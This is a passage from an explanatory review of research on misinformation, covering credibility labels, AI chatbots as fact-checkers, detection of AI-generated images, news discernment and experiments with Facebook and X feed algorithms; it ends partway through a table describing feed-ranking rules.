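Meta adopted the same approach when it ended its American third-party fact-checking programme in April 2025. Under the old programme, when fact-checkers rated a post false, Meta showed it to fewer people. A community note adds information to a post but doesn't reduce its reach. Volunteers now do the checking that paid fact-checkers used to do, and users probably see more false posts before anyone has corrected them.

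### Labels for sources

A platform could instead rate each source, giving readers a cue similar to a newspaper's masthead. Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, tested such ratings in a field experiment in May and June 2020. They offered to pay a random group of Americans to install a browser extension from NewsGuard, the company that grades news sites. In feeds and search results, the extension put a green shield beside reliable sources and a red one beside unreliable ones. Of those offered payment, 80% still had the extension running at the end of the test.

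After about three weeks, the 3,337 people who answered both surveys showed no average change in trust in the media or belief in popular false claims. Among the 968 whose browsing the researchers could track, the quality of the news they read didn't detectably change either. The experiment was large enough to rule out effects on beliefs and attitudes larger than about 0.07 standard deviations.

Most participants had little to gain from the labels. More than 65% hadn't visited a single unreliable news site in the weeks before the test, and a regular CNN reader learns nothing new from a green shield beside its name. For the tenth of participants who had read the least reliable news, the average reliability score of what they read rose by about 5% during the test and 9% in the two weeks afterwards. The researchers hadn't planned that analysis, so the result is only suggestive.

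Labels might help more with unfamiliar accounts. Prike, Butler and Ecker (2024), in *Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment*, built a simulated social network for 415 Americans and filled it with true and false trivia posted by invented users. One true claim was that the unicorn is Scotland's national animal. About half of the participants saw a credibility score out of 100 on every account. They believed more of the true claims and fewer of the false ones than the rest did.

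The scores were only a rough guide, averaging 55 for accounts that posted true claims and 42 for those that posted false ones. Participants also had their own scores, which fell when they liked or shared something false, so they may have done better because they were protecting their reputations rather than because they used other people's scores. Every post also had at least one accurate fact-check in the comments, from which a careful participant could learn the right answer. Real posts rarely have one.

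### Asking an AI assistant

A reader can now paste a claim into a chatbot and get a verdict in seconds. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) asked 1,000 people to rate the accuracy of 21 political headlines from 0 to 10. Some saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline, some saw a label from Ground News, a service that classifies outlets by political leaning, and others saw neither.

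Despite the paper's title, the Ground News labels raised the average accuracy rating slightly more than ChatGPT's assessments did. ChatGPT's influence varied less across political groups, while conservatives gave less weight to Ground News. People rated headlines highest when ChatGPT called them accurate and lowest when it called them inaccurate. The numbers of likes and shares had no detectable effect.

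Hoq and colleagues measured how accurate the headlines seemed to people, not how well people told true ones from false ones. A higher average rating is an improvement only if the headlines are true. The Ground News result is a little worrying here, because an outlet's political leaning is almost no help in judging whether a particular headline is true.

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) asked 67 people to judge whether news pictures with captions were real or fake, in three sessions over four weeks. Participants discussed the items with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, then judged them again. Their accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points after the discussion. They then judged new items without help, and by the last session their accuracy on these was 15.3 points lower than in the first. Nearly all of the decline came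 from failing to spot fakes.

The researchers see a risk that people come to depend on the chatbot. However, no comparison group did the same sessions without one, so boredom or tiredness could also explain the decline. Accuracy at the start of each session, before anyone had used the chatbot that day, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could easily be chance. This looks more like people making less effort after 40 minutes of work than losing a skill, although their skill didn't improve.

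The 21-point gain is also a best case, because Rani and colleagues tried the system on 55 items beforehand and removed the six it got wrong from the experiment. Participants who started out wrong changed their minds in 81% of conversations, so a chatbot that confidently gives the wrong verdict might mislead many people.

The largest test of how often that happens is from 2025, when journalists at 22 public broadcasters, coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, graded about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. Their report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, found that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31%, and 20% had major problems with accuracy. Companies have since replaced the models behind those answers, so the rates could be quite different now.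 The test also used general questions about current events, and checking a single claim may be easier.

Readers can catch some errors by following the chatbot's links. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* cites Reuters Institute figures that 44% of chatbot users who click through do so to verify facts, a higher share than among people who click through from search engines or social media. But the 44% covers only people who click, and someone who already has an answer has less reason to click.

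### Pictures that anyone can fake

A photograph used to be fairly good evidence for a strange story. In *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, Elmas (2026) studied a Reddit forum whose members vote on whether pictures, videos and recordings are real or AI-generated. Some submitters already know the answer and reveal it later. Elmas compared the forum's collective view with the answer for 285 of these posts.

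| | Forum said AI | Forum said real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-generated (119 posts) | 95 | 24 |
| Real (166 posts) | 55 | 111 |

The forum was right 72% of the time. Calling everything real would have scored 58%, so the members had some skill, but they mistook a third of the real items for AI. Over the year, they became more suspicious of everything. The odds of taking a real item for AI grew by about 16% a month. Members got better at catching AI items at a similar rate, though that trend narrowly missed statistical significance, so overall accuracy barely changed.

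When fakes are rarer, a larger share of the pictures people flag as fake are real. If 100 of every 1,000 pictures in a feed were AI-generated and users made errors at the forum's rates, they would flag 80 of the fakes and 298 of the real pictures, so only about one flag in five would be right. The actual share should be higher, because ordinary pictures are probably easier to judge than the ones people submit as a challenge. But most feed users also pay less attention than the members of a forum devoted to spotting fakes.

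About 70% of the members' comments that gave reasons mentioned visible or audible details such as hands, shadows or voices, and only 4% mentioned tracing the item to its source. The second figure is low partly because the forum's rules discourage posting the answer when the submitter knows it. Still, a newspaper's picture desk would try to trace a picture to its source before publishing it, and that method will keep working however realistic the fakes become.

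Warnings about AI can make people suspicious of written news too. *Echoes of Doubt (2025)* reports an experiment in which information about generative AI made news less believable. Harris similarly noted that exaggerated reports about misinformation can lower trust.

Newspapers might benefit from convincing fakes, however. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, argue that readers can trust a newspaper less and still want it more. For example, if a newspaper's reports have an error of 2 on some scale and a feed's have an error of 5, fakes might add 4 to the feed's error but only 1 to the newspaper's, because its staff catch most of them. The newspaper's error rises to 3 and the feed's to 9, so the newspaper is less reliable than before, but its lead over the feed has doubled from 3 to 6.

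Campante and colleagues tested the idea with Süddeutsche Zeitung, a large German daily, in February and March 2025. About 17,000 readers took a quiz on the newspaper's site. Half tried to pick out AI-generated pictures and got 28% right, while the others answered easier questions about where real pictures came from. The AI quiz increased concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations. It also slightly lowered trust in every outlet and platform in the survey, including Süddeutsche Zeitung, with an overall fall of 0.05 standard deviations (an earlier abstract gave 0.1).

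Even so, the people who took the AI quiz visited the newspaper's pages about 2.5% more often over the next three days. The extra visits came from people going directly to the site, not through social media. After five months, roughly 2.9% of the quiz-takers had cancelled their subscriptions, compared with 4.1% of the others.

The effect on concern may not last. In a follow-up survey of 1,683 people in February 2026, Campante and colleagues found no difference between the groups. The original participants were also unusual in that 94% already subscribed to the newspaper. The extra visits came from its heaviest readers, while the lightest readers didn't change their habits. The experiment suggests that fakes may help a newspaper keep its customers, but it doesn't show that someone who gets the news from Instagram would respond to them by buying a newspaper.

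## Do social media users know less or believe more falsehoods?

In the best American data, people who spend more time on social media tell true claims from false ones about as well as anyone else. In surveys across Europe, though, people who get a lot of news from social media tend to know less about politics, and in a few countries they hold more false beliefs about vaccines and climate change. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because researchers scored the answers differently and compared different people.

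### Telling true from false, or doubting everything

Suppose two invented readers, Ben and Carla, rate five claims from 1 ("definitely false") to 6 ("definitely true").

| Claim | Ben | Carla |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True claim 1 | 6 | 5 |
| True claim 2 | 4 | 3 |
| True claim 3 | 3 | 2 |
| False claim 1 | 4 | 3 |
| False claim 2 | 2 | 1 |

Carla rates every claim one point lower than Ben. Ben's average is 4.33 for true claims and 3.00 for false ones, and Carla's averages are 3.33 and 2.00. The difference is 1.33 for both, so their discernment is the same. If a rating of 4 or more counts as belief, Ben believes two of the three true claims and one of the two false ones, while Carla believes one true claim and no false ones. A researcher who asked only about false claims would therefore wrongly conclude that Carla was better at spotting them.

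Signal detection theory, a method for studying how well people tell signal from noise, gives each person two scores. Sensitivity measures discernment, and response bias measures a tendency to answer "true" or "false". Ben's sensitivity is calculated by pairing each true claim with each false one. He gets a point for each pair in which he rated the true claim higher, and half a point for each tie. He gets 4.5 points from six pairs, or 0.75, and so does Carla. Guessing would score about 0.5, and perfect discernment would score 1.

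In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay pooled 67 articles in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of real-world news stories, both true and false. People rated true news as much more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations (95% interval 1.01 to 1.22). On a scale from 0 to 1, the unweighted averages were 0.60 for true news and 0.36 for false news. Perfect ratings would be 1 and 0, so people were off by 0.40 on true stories and 0.36 on false ones. In the full analysis, people doubted true news more than they believed false news, by 0.32 standard deviations (0.24 to 0.39).

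This doubt can lead people to reject many true stories, because most news is true. Pfänder and Altay imagine one group that accepts 50% of true stories and 20% of false ones, and another that accepts 80% and 50%. In both groups, the acceptance rate is 30 points higher for true stories than for false ones. If each group sees 1,000 stories, 20 of them false, the suspicious group believes 4 falsehoods and rejects 490 true stories, while the trusting group believes 10 and rejects 196. The suspicious group therefore believes 6 fewer falsehoods but rejects 294 more true stories.

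The way a story looks in a feed seems to affect scepticism more than discernment. Studies that showed headlines with a picture and an introductory line, as Facebook does, found more scepticism than studies that used plain headlines, by 0.33 standard deviations. Discernment was also slightly higher, but the difference could easily be chance (0.11, interval -0.12 to 0.33). Agadjanian and colleagues found that people believed true stories slightly less on Facebook, but did not test false ones. The pooled results suggest that belief in false stories falls too, although the studies differed in more than format.

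People are probably worse at telling true news from false outside these experiments. Most of the researchers took their false stories from fact-checking sites, which tend to cover clearly refutable claims. In three of the papers, researchers instead collected headlines as outlets published them and had people rate them soon afterwards. The 10,170 Americans who took part were less discerning than the overall average and erred towards believing too much. Asking people to judge accuracy may also make them more careful than they are while scrolling.

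### Following the same people over time

Those averages include people who use social media and people who don't, so we can't tell from them whether using it makes anyone worse at judging news. Garrett and seven colleagues, with Qin Li as lead author, tested this with two panels run by the polling company YouGov. The first covered the 2020 election, with five surveys about two weeks apart between 17 September and 23 November. It started with 1,400 people, half of whom had agreed to let YouGov record which apps and websites they used. The second covered the Covid pandemic, with seven monthly surveys from December 2020 to June 2021, and all 1,200 participants had agreed to the tracking. The researchers could measure social media use from the tracking data for 624 people in the election panel and 1,010 in the Covid panel.

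Before each survey, the researchers looked for news stories that had recently drawn a lot of engagement on social media. They wrote short statements of what the stories claimed, some true and some false. Participants then rated these statements on a six-point scale. Average sensitivity was about 0.75 in both panels.

Garrett and colleagues then estimated how sensitivity varied with use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Instagram. They asked people how much they used each platform and took three measures from the tracking data: minutes per day, visits per day, and the number of different hours in the day when a person visited.

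They analysed the results with a within-between model. Suppose Dana spends 20 minutes a day on Facebook in September and 40 in October, and has a sensitivity of 0.80 both times. Eli spends 100 minutes and then 120, and scores 0.70 both times. Eli uses Facebook 80 minutes a day more than Dana and scores 0.10 lower, which looks like harm. But neither of them did any worse in the month when they used Facebook more. The model separates these two facts:

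score = *a* + *W* × (use this month − the person's average use) + *B* × (the person's average use) + error

In this example, *B* is −0.10/80, or −0.00125 per minute, and *W* is zero. Eli may have left school earlier than Dana or care less about politics, and either could make *B* negative. Neither can affect *W*, because Eli's schooling and long-standing interests are the same in both months.

*W* can still mislead if something else changes at the same time. For example, a dramatic week in an election might make people both open Twitter more often and pay closer attention to the news. *W* also doesn't capture slow damage. If ten years on Facebook had already lowered Eli's score, that would show up in *B*, along with the effects of schooling and everything else.

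Only three estimates were statistically significant, and all three came from people's own reports of how much they used a platform. The table gives the change in sensitivity for each unit of reported use, with intervals calculated from the standard errors.

| Self-reported use | Change in sensitivity | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube, election panel | +0.011 | 0.005 to 0.017 |
| YouTube, Covid panel | +0.008 | 0.004 to 0.012 |
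| Twitter, Covid panel | +0.008 | 0.002 to 0.014 |

All three improvements are small, and none appeared in the tracking data. The researchers suspect that errors in how people report their own use produced them. They found no significant decline on any platform by any measure, including among people who called a platform their most important source of news. Political ideology made no consistent difference.

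The standard errors for the estimates in the table are 0.002 and 0.003. If the estimates for self-reported Facebook and Instagram use were about as precise, a decline of more than about 0.006 per unit would have been detectable. A decline of 0.006 is less than one extra mistake per hundred pairs of claims.

This is good evidence against a large, general effect, but total time on a platform is a crude measure, because an hour on Facebook might be spent on Associated Press reports, invented cures or family photos. The claims had also done well on social media, so heavy users had probably seen more of both the true and the false ones, which could make them look more discerning than they would on other news. And the study compared using Facebook more with using it less. Someone who cut back may have slept more instead of reading a newspaper, so the study can't show whether a newspaper would have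 informed them better.

An earlier study did find a little harm. Garrett (2019), in *Social media's contribution to political misperceptions in U.S. Presidential elections*, surveyed Americans three times during each of the 2012 and 2016 campaigns. The 2012 survey began with 1,004 people and covered four falsehoods about Barack Obama, such as that he is a Muslim, and four about Mitt Romney. When people used social media more for politics, their beliefs about Obama became slightly less accurate. The 90% interval for the change in accuracy, scored out of five, was -0.120 to -0.003 for each step up a five-point scale of use. At the middle of that interval, going from no use to daily use would lower accuracy by about a quarter of a point.

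The evidence for even this effect is weak. The usual 95% interval would be slightly wider, from roughly -0.13 to 0.01, which includes zero. The estimate for Romney was close to zero, with a 90% interval from -0.104 to 0.125. In 2016, when the questions concerned issues such as immigrants and crime, Garrett found no overall effect. Among Facebook users, however, more use of social media went with slightly more accurate beliefs than it did among people who used only other platforms. In 2012 the harm seemed greatest among strong partisans, so an average near zero could hide harm to some people.

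### Surveys that find a gap

The main evidence on the other side comes from Van Aelst, Gehle and colleagues (2026), in *News Use, Political Knowledge, and Misperceptions in 18 Countries*. They surveyed 26,000 people in sixteen European countries, Israel and the United States in May and June 2022. To test knowledge, they asked four multiple-choice questions, including who the country's health minister was and which of several countries was not in NATO. To measure misperceptions, they asked people how certain they were that each of four statements was true or false, including one that Covid-19 vaccines can change a person's DNA.

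The table compares the heaviest users of each source with those who used it least, after adjusting for age, gender, education, political interest, ideology and use of the other sources. The rows for public and commercial television come from a second model, which replaced general television and newspaper use with specific kinds of outlet.

| News source | Political knowledge | Misperceptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
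| Newspapers | 40% more | 11% fewer |
| Television news | 8% more | 26% fewer |
| Social media | 21% less | 14% more |
| Messaging apps | 66% less | 86% more |
| Public broadcasters | 64% more | Almost 50% fewer |
| Commercial television | 39% less | 28% more |

The knowledge percentages probably refer to odds, not the number of right answers, because the gap for messaging apps is above 100% in several countries and nobody can answer more than 100% fewer questions correctly. If so, someone with a 50% chance of getting a question right would have about a 45% chance as a heavy user of social media news, or 0.2 fewer right answers on a four-question quiz. As a heavy newspaper reader, they would have about a 58% chance. The gap between the two, which is the one that matters to someone choosing between them, is about 13 percentage points.

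Neither social media result holds in every country. Heavy users knew significantly less in six of the 18 countries, with the largest gap in Norway. They held significantly more misperceptions only in Switzerland and Italy. Nieman Lab, a site that covers journalism research, describes a similar null result from Mexico, where Sebastián Valenzuela and colleagues interviewed 1,750 people during the 2021 midterm elections. They found no significant correlation between getting news on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube, Instagram or WhatsApp and believing political misinformation.

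Commercial television did at least as badly as social media on both measures in the survey by Van Aelst and colleagues. In Poland, the heaviest viewers of the public broadcaster, which the government of the time had politicised, held 69% more misperceptions than people who didn't watch it. So the survey is better evidence for good public broadcasting than for traditional news in general.

Messaging apps had the worst results, but a ranking algorithm doesn't explain them, because WhatsApp shows messages in a chat in the order people send them.

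Another survey from the same spring directly measured how well people tell true claims from false ones. In *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill?*, Gehle, Schemer and colleagues (2026) asked 19,037 people in 19 countries to rate ten true and false claims about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Scores for this ability, which the paper calls sensitivity, averaged 0.615. The heaviest newspaper readers scored 0.016 higher than people who never read a newspaper for news, after adjustment, and the heaviest users of messaging apps scored 0.016 lower. Social media and television use made no detectable difference.

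A score of 0.016 means 1.6 more correct pairs in every hundred. On these figures, someone who relied on a feed would be at a slight disadvantage compared with someone who relied on a newspaper, but not compared with someone who relied on television news.

The way Van Aelst and colleagues measured misperceptions may explain why they found a problem with social media and Gehle and colleagues did not. Three of their four statements were false, so the scale partly measures how readily people say "true". Gehle and colleagues found that social media users were less sceptical than other people of true and false claims alike. If heavy users rate every statement 0.2 points closer to "true" on a five-point scale than other people do, their misperception scores are 0.2 higher on each of the three false statements and 0.2 lower on the true one. Their average is then 0.1 higher, although their discernment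 is the same. They would differ from other people in the way Ben differs from Carla.

This can't explain the gap in political knowledge, because the knowledge questions were multiple choice.

### How interest, age and education could produce the gap

Political interest could explain much of the gap in knowledge. Suppose that interested people answer 70% of questions correctly and uninterested people answer 40%, whatever news source they use. Suppose also that 700 of every 1,000 people who rely on newspapers are interested, compared with 300 of every 1,000 who rely on social media. The newspaper group would average 61% and the social media group 49%, a 12-point gap that neither source caused.

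Van Aelst and colleagues did adjust for interest, but the adjustment is only as accurate as the measure of interest. Suppose one person in five misreports their interest, in either direction. Among people who say they are interested, 90% of the newspaper readers really are, but only 63% of the social media users. The newspaper readers therefore average 67% and the social media users 59%. The gap is also about 8 points among people who say they are uninterested. Adjusting for the answers removes only a third of the original gap, when it should have removed all of it.

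Age could have a similar effect. People learn the names of institutions and politicians over decades, and young people use social media for news the most. Van Aelst and colleagues found that age and political interest predicted knowledge more strongly than news use did, while education was a modest predictor. In the Ukraine survey, education (0.025) and interest (0.033) were each associated with a bigger difference in sensitivity than any news source was. Angelucci and Prat (2024), in *Is Journalistic Truth Dead?*, also found that Americans' chances of picking out a true political story varied widely with their socioeconomic position.

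Age is easy to record accurately, so adjusting for it should work better than adjusting for interest. Years of education are easy to record too, but people with the same degree can differ a lot in how much they read or how well they reason.

Adjustment can also remove part of the real effect. If years of scrolling past politics have made someone less interested in it, and they know less as a result, a model that holds interest fixed will hide that harm. Van Aelst and colleagues think their results mainly reflect effects of the media people use. They may be right about part of the gap, but surveying each person only once can't show how much of it media use caused.

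### Learning nothing, or losing knowledge

Amsalem and Zoizner (2023), in *Do people learn about politics on social media?*, pooled 76 studies with 442,136 participants. The observational studies, which measure people's ordinary use, showed no evidence that people learned anything about politics from social media. In experiments, people learned only a little. The results were similar across platforms, countries and types of knowledge.

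People may be able to learn from political posts but rarely see or read them, which would explain why experiments and studies of ordinary use find different results. Experimenters usually show participants some political information. Van Aelst and colleagues point out that political news makes up a tiny share of most people's feeds and people mostly open these apps for entertainment or to keep up with friends.

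The 76 studies are consistent with people knowing less if they replace traditional news with social media, but no less if they use both. Suppose a newspaper teaches its reader three facts a week and a feed teaches none. A reader who adds the feed and keeps the newspaper still learns three facts a week, but one who replaces the newspaper with the feed learns none and is 156 facts behind after a year, even if nothing in the feed is false.

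That argument depends on news teaching people something. In *News Informs and Boosts Discernment*, Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak (2025) surveyed 3,395 people in France and Germany twice. People who followed more news at the start gained more knowledge of current events between the two surveys. This is better evidence than a single survey, because knowing more at the start doesn't by itself produce a bigger gain, though interested people may still learn faster from the same news. The researchers conclude that news also improves discernment, in line with an earlier study by Altay and two other colleagues. The 2025 paper reports similar benefits from following news accounts on Instagram and WhatsApp, so the news doesn't have to come from a publisher's own site.

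### Feeling informed

Van Aelst and colleagues cite several studies of "news snacking", in which people who glanced at headlines and short posts without reading further thought they were learning when they weren't. A feed makes snacking easy, though the front page of a news site does too.

Measures of belief can also miss false confidence. On the misperception scale that Van Aelst and colleagues used, 1 means certain and right, 3 means "don't know" and 5 means certain and wrong. Someone who answers "don't know" to all four statements averages 3, and so does someone who is certain about all four but wrong about two. These two voters would probably behave very differently, but a feed that turned the first into the second would not change the average.

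Angelucci and Prat separated confident answers from unsure ones in monthly surveys of 15,000 Americans in total. When people saw one true political story and one fake one, 47% confidently chose the true story, 3% confidently chose the fake one, and the other half were unsure. If the same holds for people who rely on feeds, far more of them will be unsure about a big political story than confidently wrong.

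Kang and colleagues suggest that even the overconfident users in their study may assume political posts are false until they check them in traditional news. A person with that habit would reject many true posts at first, as Carla does, but might later correct some of those mistakes by reading a newspaper.

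## Does the ranking algorithm itself change what people see and believe?

Surveys and panels can't separate the effect of ranking from the effect of everything else on a platform, so researchers have run experiments that change only the ranking.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared chronological and ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. From 24 September to 23 December, randomly chosen volunteers had chronological feeds, while the others kept the usual ranked ones. The table uses figures from the team's own summary, NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). The figures in the chronological columns come from applying the summary's percentage changes to its averages.

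| Share of posts in the feed | Facebook, ranked | Facebook, chronological | Instagram, ranked | Instagram, chronological |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | 4.4% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Political | 13.5% | 15.6% | 5.3% | 5.6% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | 1.8% | 1.6% | No decrease |

Replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one raised the share of untrustworthy material by 68.8% on Facebook and 22.1% on Instagram. If ranking filled feeds with falsehoods, the share should have fallen. Chronological order favours accounts that post constantly, and it probably also removes some of the penalties that Meta applies to sources with a record of falsehoods.

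Facebook's ranked feed contained more uncivil posts than its chronological feed. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a similar pattern on Bluesky, a smaller network, where chronological feeds showed people less contentious content than engagement-based ones. But civility is not a measure of accuracy, and on Facebook ranking increased uncivil content while reducing untrustworthy content.

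Volunteers with chronological Facebook feeds also spent about a fifth less time on Facebook than those with ranked feeds (37% more than the average American user, compared with 73% more). If both groups scrolled at the same speed, the chronological group saw about a third more untrustworthy posts in total than the ranked group, and about 9% fewer political ones.

After three months, Guess and colleagues detected no difference between the groups in political knowledge, polarisation or other key attitudes. Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the wider project, said they didn't know why. Three months may have been too short, or people may have learned about the election mostly from other sources.

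### Removing reshares and like-minded posts

The same lead researchers also removed reshared posts from the Facebook feeds of another randomly chosen group. This cut untrustworthy content by 30.6%, from 2.6% of the feed to about 1.8%. But it also cut political news by more than half, and participants ended up knowing less about the news. The drop was clear among participants, but the researchers were less certain it would hold for all Facebook users.

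Guess explained that content from trustworthy sources is even more common among reshares than misleading content. Suppose 1,000 posts in someone's feed include 40 political news items and 26 posts from untrustworthy sources. Removing reshares would take away at least 20 of the news items and about 8 of the untrustworthy posts. Even if all 8 were political news, at least 12 of the lost news items would have come from sources with no record of falsehoods.

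Removing reshares from people's feeds left them less informed. This is some of the best evidence that people learn from news they come across in a feed, which studies of ordinary use have mostly failed to detect. Removing reshares also reduced the number of bad posts people saw, so counting bad posts is a poor way to judge a feed.

A third experiment tested the worry that feeds surround people with others who agree with them. The median Facebook user got 50.4% of their content from politically like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other side. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes an experiment with 23,377 users that cut like-minded content by about a third. People saw more from the other side, but there was no measurable effect on eight outcomes, including belief in false claims. With that many people, the confidence interval around a difference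 would extend only about 0.03 standard deviations either way, or slightly more after weighting. Nguyen's argument about missing stories may still be right, because the researchers changed how much people heard from each side but didn't supply particular stories that their feeds had left out.

### Facebook's emergency measures

Around the 2020 election, Meta made 63 temporary changes, known as "break-glass" measures, to its ranked feed to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. These measures changed the feed that Guess and colleagues were using as the normal one, and their paper didn't report them.

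*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) looked for their effect in a separate Meta dataset of news links covering more than a thousand outlets. Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower between 3 November 2020, the day of the election, and 8 March 2021. They argue that this could account for a considerable part of the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds, and that readers may have wrongly concluded that Facebook's everyday algorithm reduces misinformation.

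A rough calculation suggests that the measures explain only part of the gap between the feeds. Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, which is equivalent to 68.8% more in the chronological feed than in the ranked one. The period after the election covers 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the measures cut the ranked feed's share of untrustworthy content by 24% on those days and did not affect the chronological feed, the ranked feed would still have had about 32% less without them. If they had cut the share by 24% throughout the experiment, that figure would be 22%. To explain the entire gap, they would have had to cut the share by about 73% after the election.

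The calculation combines two different counts. Bagchi and colleagues counted links to poorly rated sites, while Guess and colleagues counted everything posted by sources that had repeatedly shared misinformation. Bagchi and colleagues also note that a surge in election falsehoods may have hidden part of the effect of Facebook's measures. Still, Facebook's ranking in 2020 probably filtered out some untrustworthy material in an ordinary week, though less than the published figure suggests.

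Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different alternative to the usual ranking might have produced different results. That doesn't answer the criticism, which is about a change in the usual ranking itself. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a later critique of research done with Meta, says that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the measures, and argues that this casts doubt on the reliability of the data.

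The measures cast less doubt on the finding about beliefs. If they left unusually little untrustworthy material in the ranked feed, the two groups differed more than usual in how much of it they saw, and the researchers still detected no difference in knowledge or attitudes. In the experiment that removed untrustworthy sources, the measures would have made the groups more alike. As UTS points out, the comparison group wasn't using everyday Facebook either, so there was less of this material to remove.

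Bagchi and colleagues also warn that a company could adjust its algorithm to look better if it knew researchers were studying it. They don't show that Meta did this, but outsiders can't check, because Meta hasn't published when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed, called "For you", and a chronological one, called "Following". Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could therefore run the experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* without the company's help. They recruited active US users through YouGov, asked which feed each person already used, then paid everyone to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed. About 85% said they had kept to it always or most of the time.

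Of the 4,965 people who finished, 3,759 had started on the ranked feed and 1,206 on the chronological one, so the researchers were running two experiments. In one, about half of the chronological group switched to the ranked feed. In the other, about half of the ranked group switched to the chronological feed. The researchers compared the people who switched with those who had started on the same feed and stayed on it.

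| Outcome | Change when switched on (percentage points) | 95% interval | Change when switched off (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | 0.7 to 8.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | 0.8 to 10.2 | -1.0 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | +7.4 | 1.8 to 13.0 | -0.8 |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 | 0.5 to 7.0 | +0.2 |
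| Follows any political activist | +2.3 | -0.1 to 4.8 | -0.7 |

The Republican priorities were issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. None of the changes from switching the algorithm off was statistically significant.

Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to take an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Switching it off moved them by 0.02 (interval about -0.03 to 0.06, calculated from the reported p-value). If switching it off reversed the effect of switching it on, the estimate should have been near -0.12. That is well outside the interval, so imprecision doesn't explain the lack of a clear effect.

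Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party. The shift in opinion seems to have come from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

### Fewer news outlets and more activists

Several hundred participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see in each feed. News organisations supplied 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11.3% in the ranked one. The researchers' adjusted estimate of this drop was 58.1%. The share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, and the share from entertainment accounts from 42.4% to 51.6%.

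The algorithm raised the share of conservative posts from 14.6% to 17.1%, but the share of liberal posts only from 32.0% to 33.0%. Part of the reason is that participants' chronological feeds had more posts from liberal news outlets (8.5%) than from conservative ones (3.2%). The algorithm cut both by more than half, so it removed more posts from liberal outlets.

Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm had changed whom people followed, and that this is why their opinions didn't change back. Suppose a woman follows 50 accounts that each post twice a day, so her chronological feed has 100 posts a day. She switches to the ranked feed, sees posts from five activists who each post ten times a day, and follows them. When she switches back, her chronological feed has 150 posts a day, and a third of them come from accounts she found through the algorithm.

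The data support this. The researchers compared what participants' chronological feeds contained, or would have contained, at the end of the experiment. People who had switched the algorithm on had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in those feeds than people who had stayed on the chronological feed. Most participants had used the ranked feed before the experiment, so many had presumably already followed accounts that the algorithm suggested, and switching it off didn't remove those accounts.

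This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Switching the algorithm on led only about 4 more people in 100 to follow any conservative account, but about 7 more in 100 to turn against Zelensky. The confidence intervals are wide, and people who already followed conservative accounts may have added more. Still, some people probably changed their minds because of what the ranked feed showed them directly, and seven weeks on a chronological feed may be too short for that effect to fade.

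The people who switched the algorithm on were also unusual, because they had previously chosen to avoid it. They were slightly older and better educated than the others and used X more for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and still found the asymmetry, but acknowledge they couldn't rule out differences in personality.

The experiment measured opinions, and the paper reports no test of political knowledge or of belief in true and false claims. Giving crime a higher priority isn't itself a factual mistake, since people may do so after learning something true about crime, believing something false or seeing the subject more often. The loss of news posts is more worrying, because removing reshares on Facebook cut political news by a similar proportion and lowered people's knowledge. X's ranking may also lower knowledge, but this experiment can't show whether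 it does.

Researchers can also change a ranked feed without replacing it. NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) discusses an experiment on X in which researchers used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down. This changed how people felt about the opposing party, although switching X's whole algorithm on or off had not. Moving certain kinds of posts can therefore affect people's feelings even if the platform's own algorithm has no detectable effect on them.

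### An experiment that scored accuracy

*Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2024) measured accuracy using a miniature platform with about 1,500 American participants. A further version of the paper came out in April 2026.

About 500 people first voted on 72 short posts, 12 on each of six topics. Each post argued for or against a claim, and people could upvote it, downvote it or pass. About 1,000 other people then rated each claim from 0 to 100, read a feed of three posts about it and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned each person in this second group to one of five ranking rules.

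| Ranking rule | The three posts in the feed |
| --- | --- |
| Random | Any three |
| Engagement | Those with the most votes of either kind |
| Personalised engagement | Those with the most upvotes from the reader's own political side |
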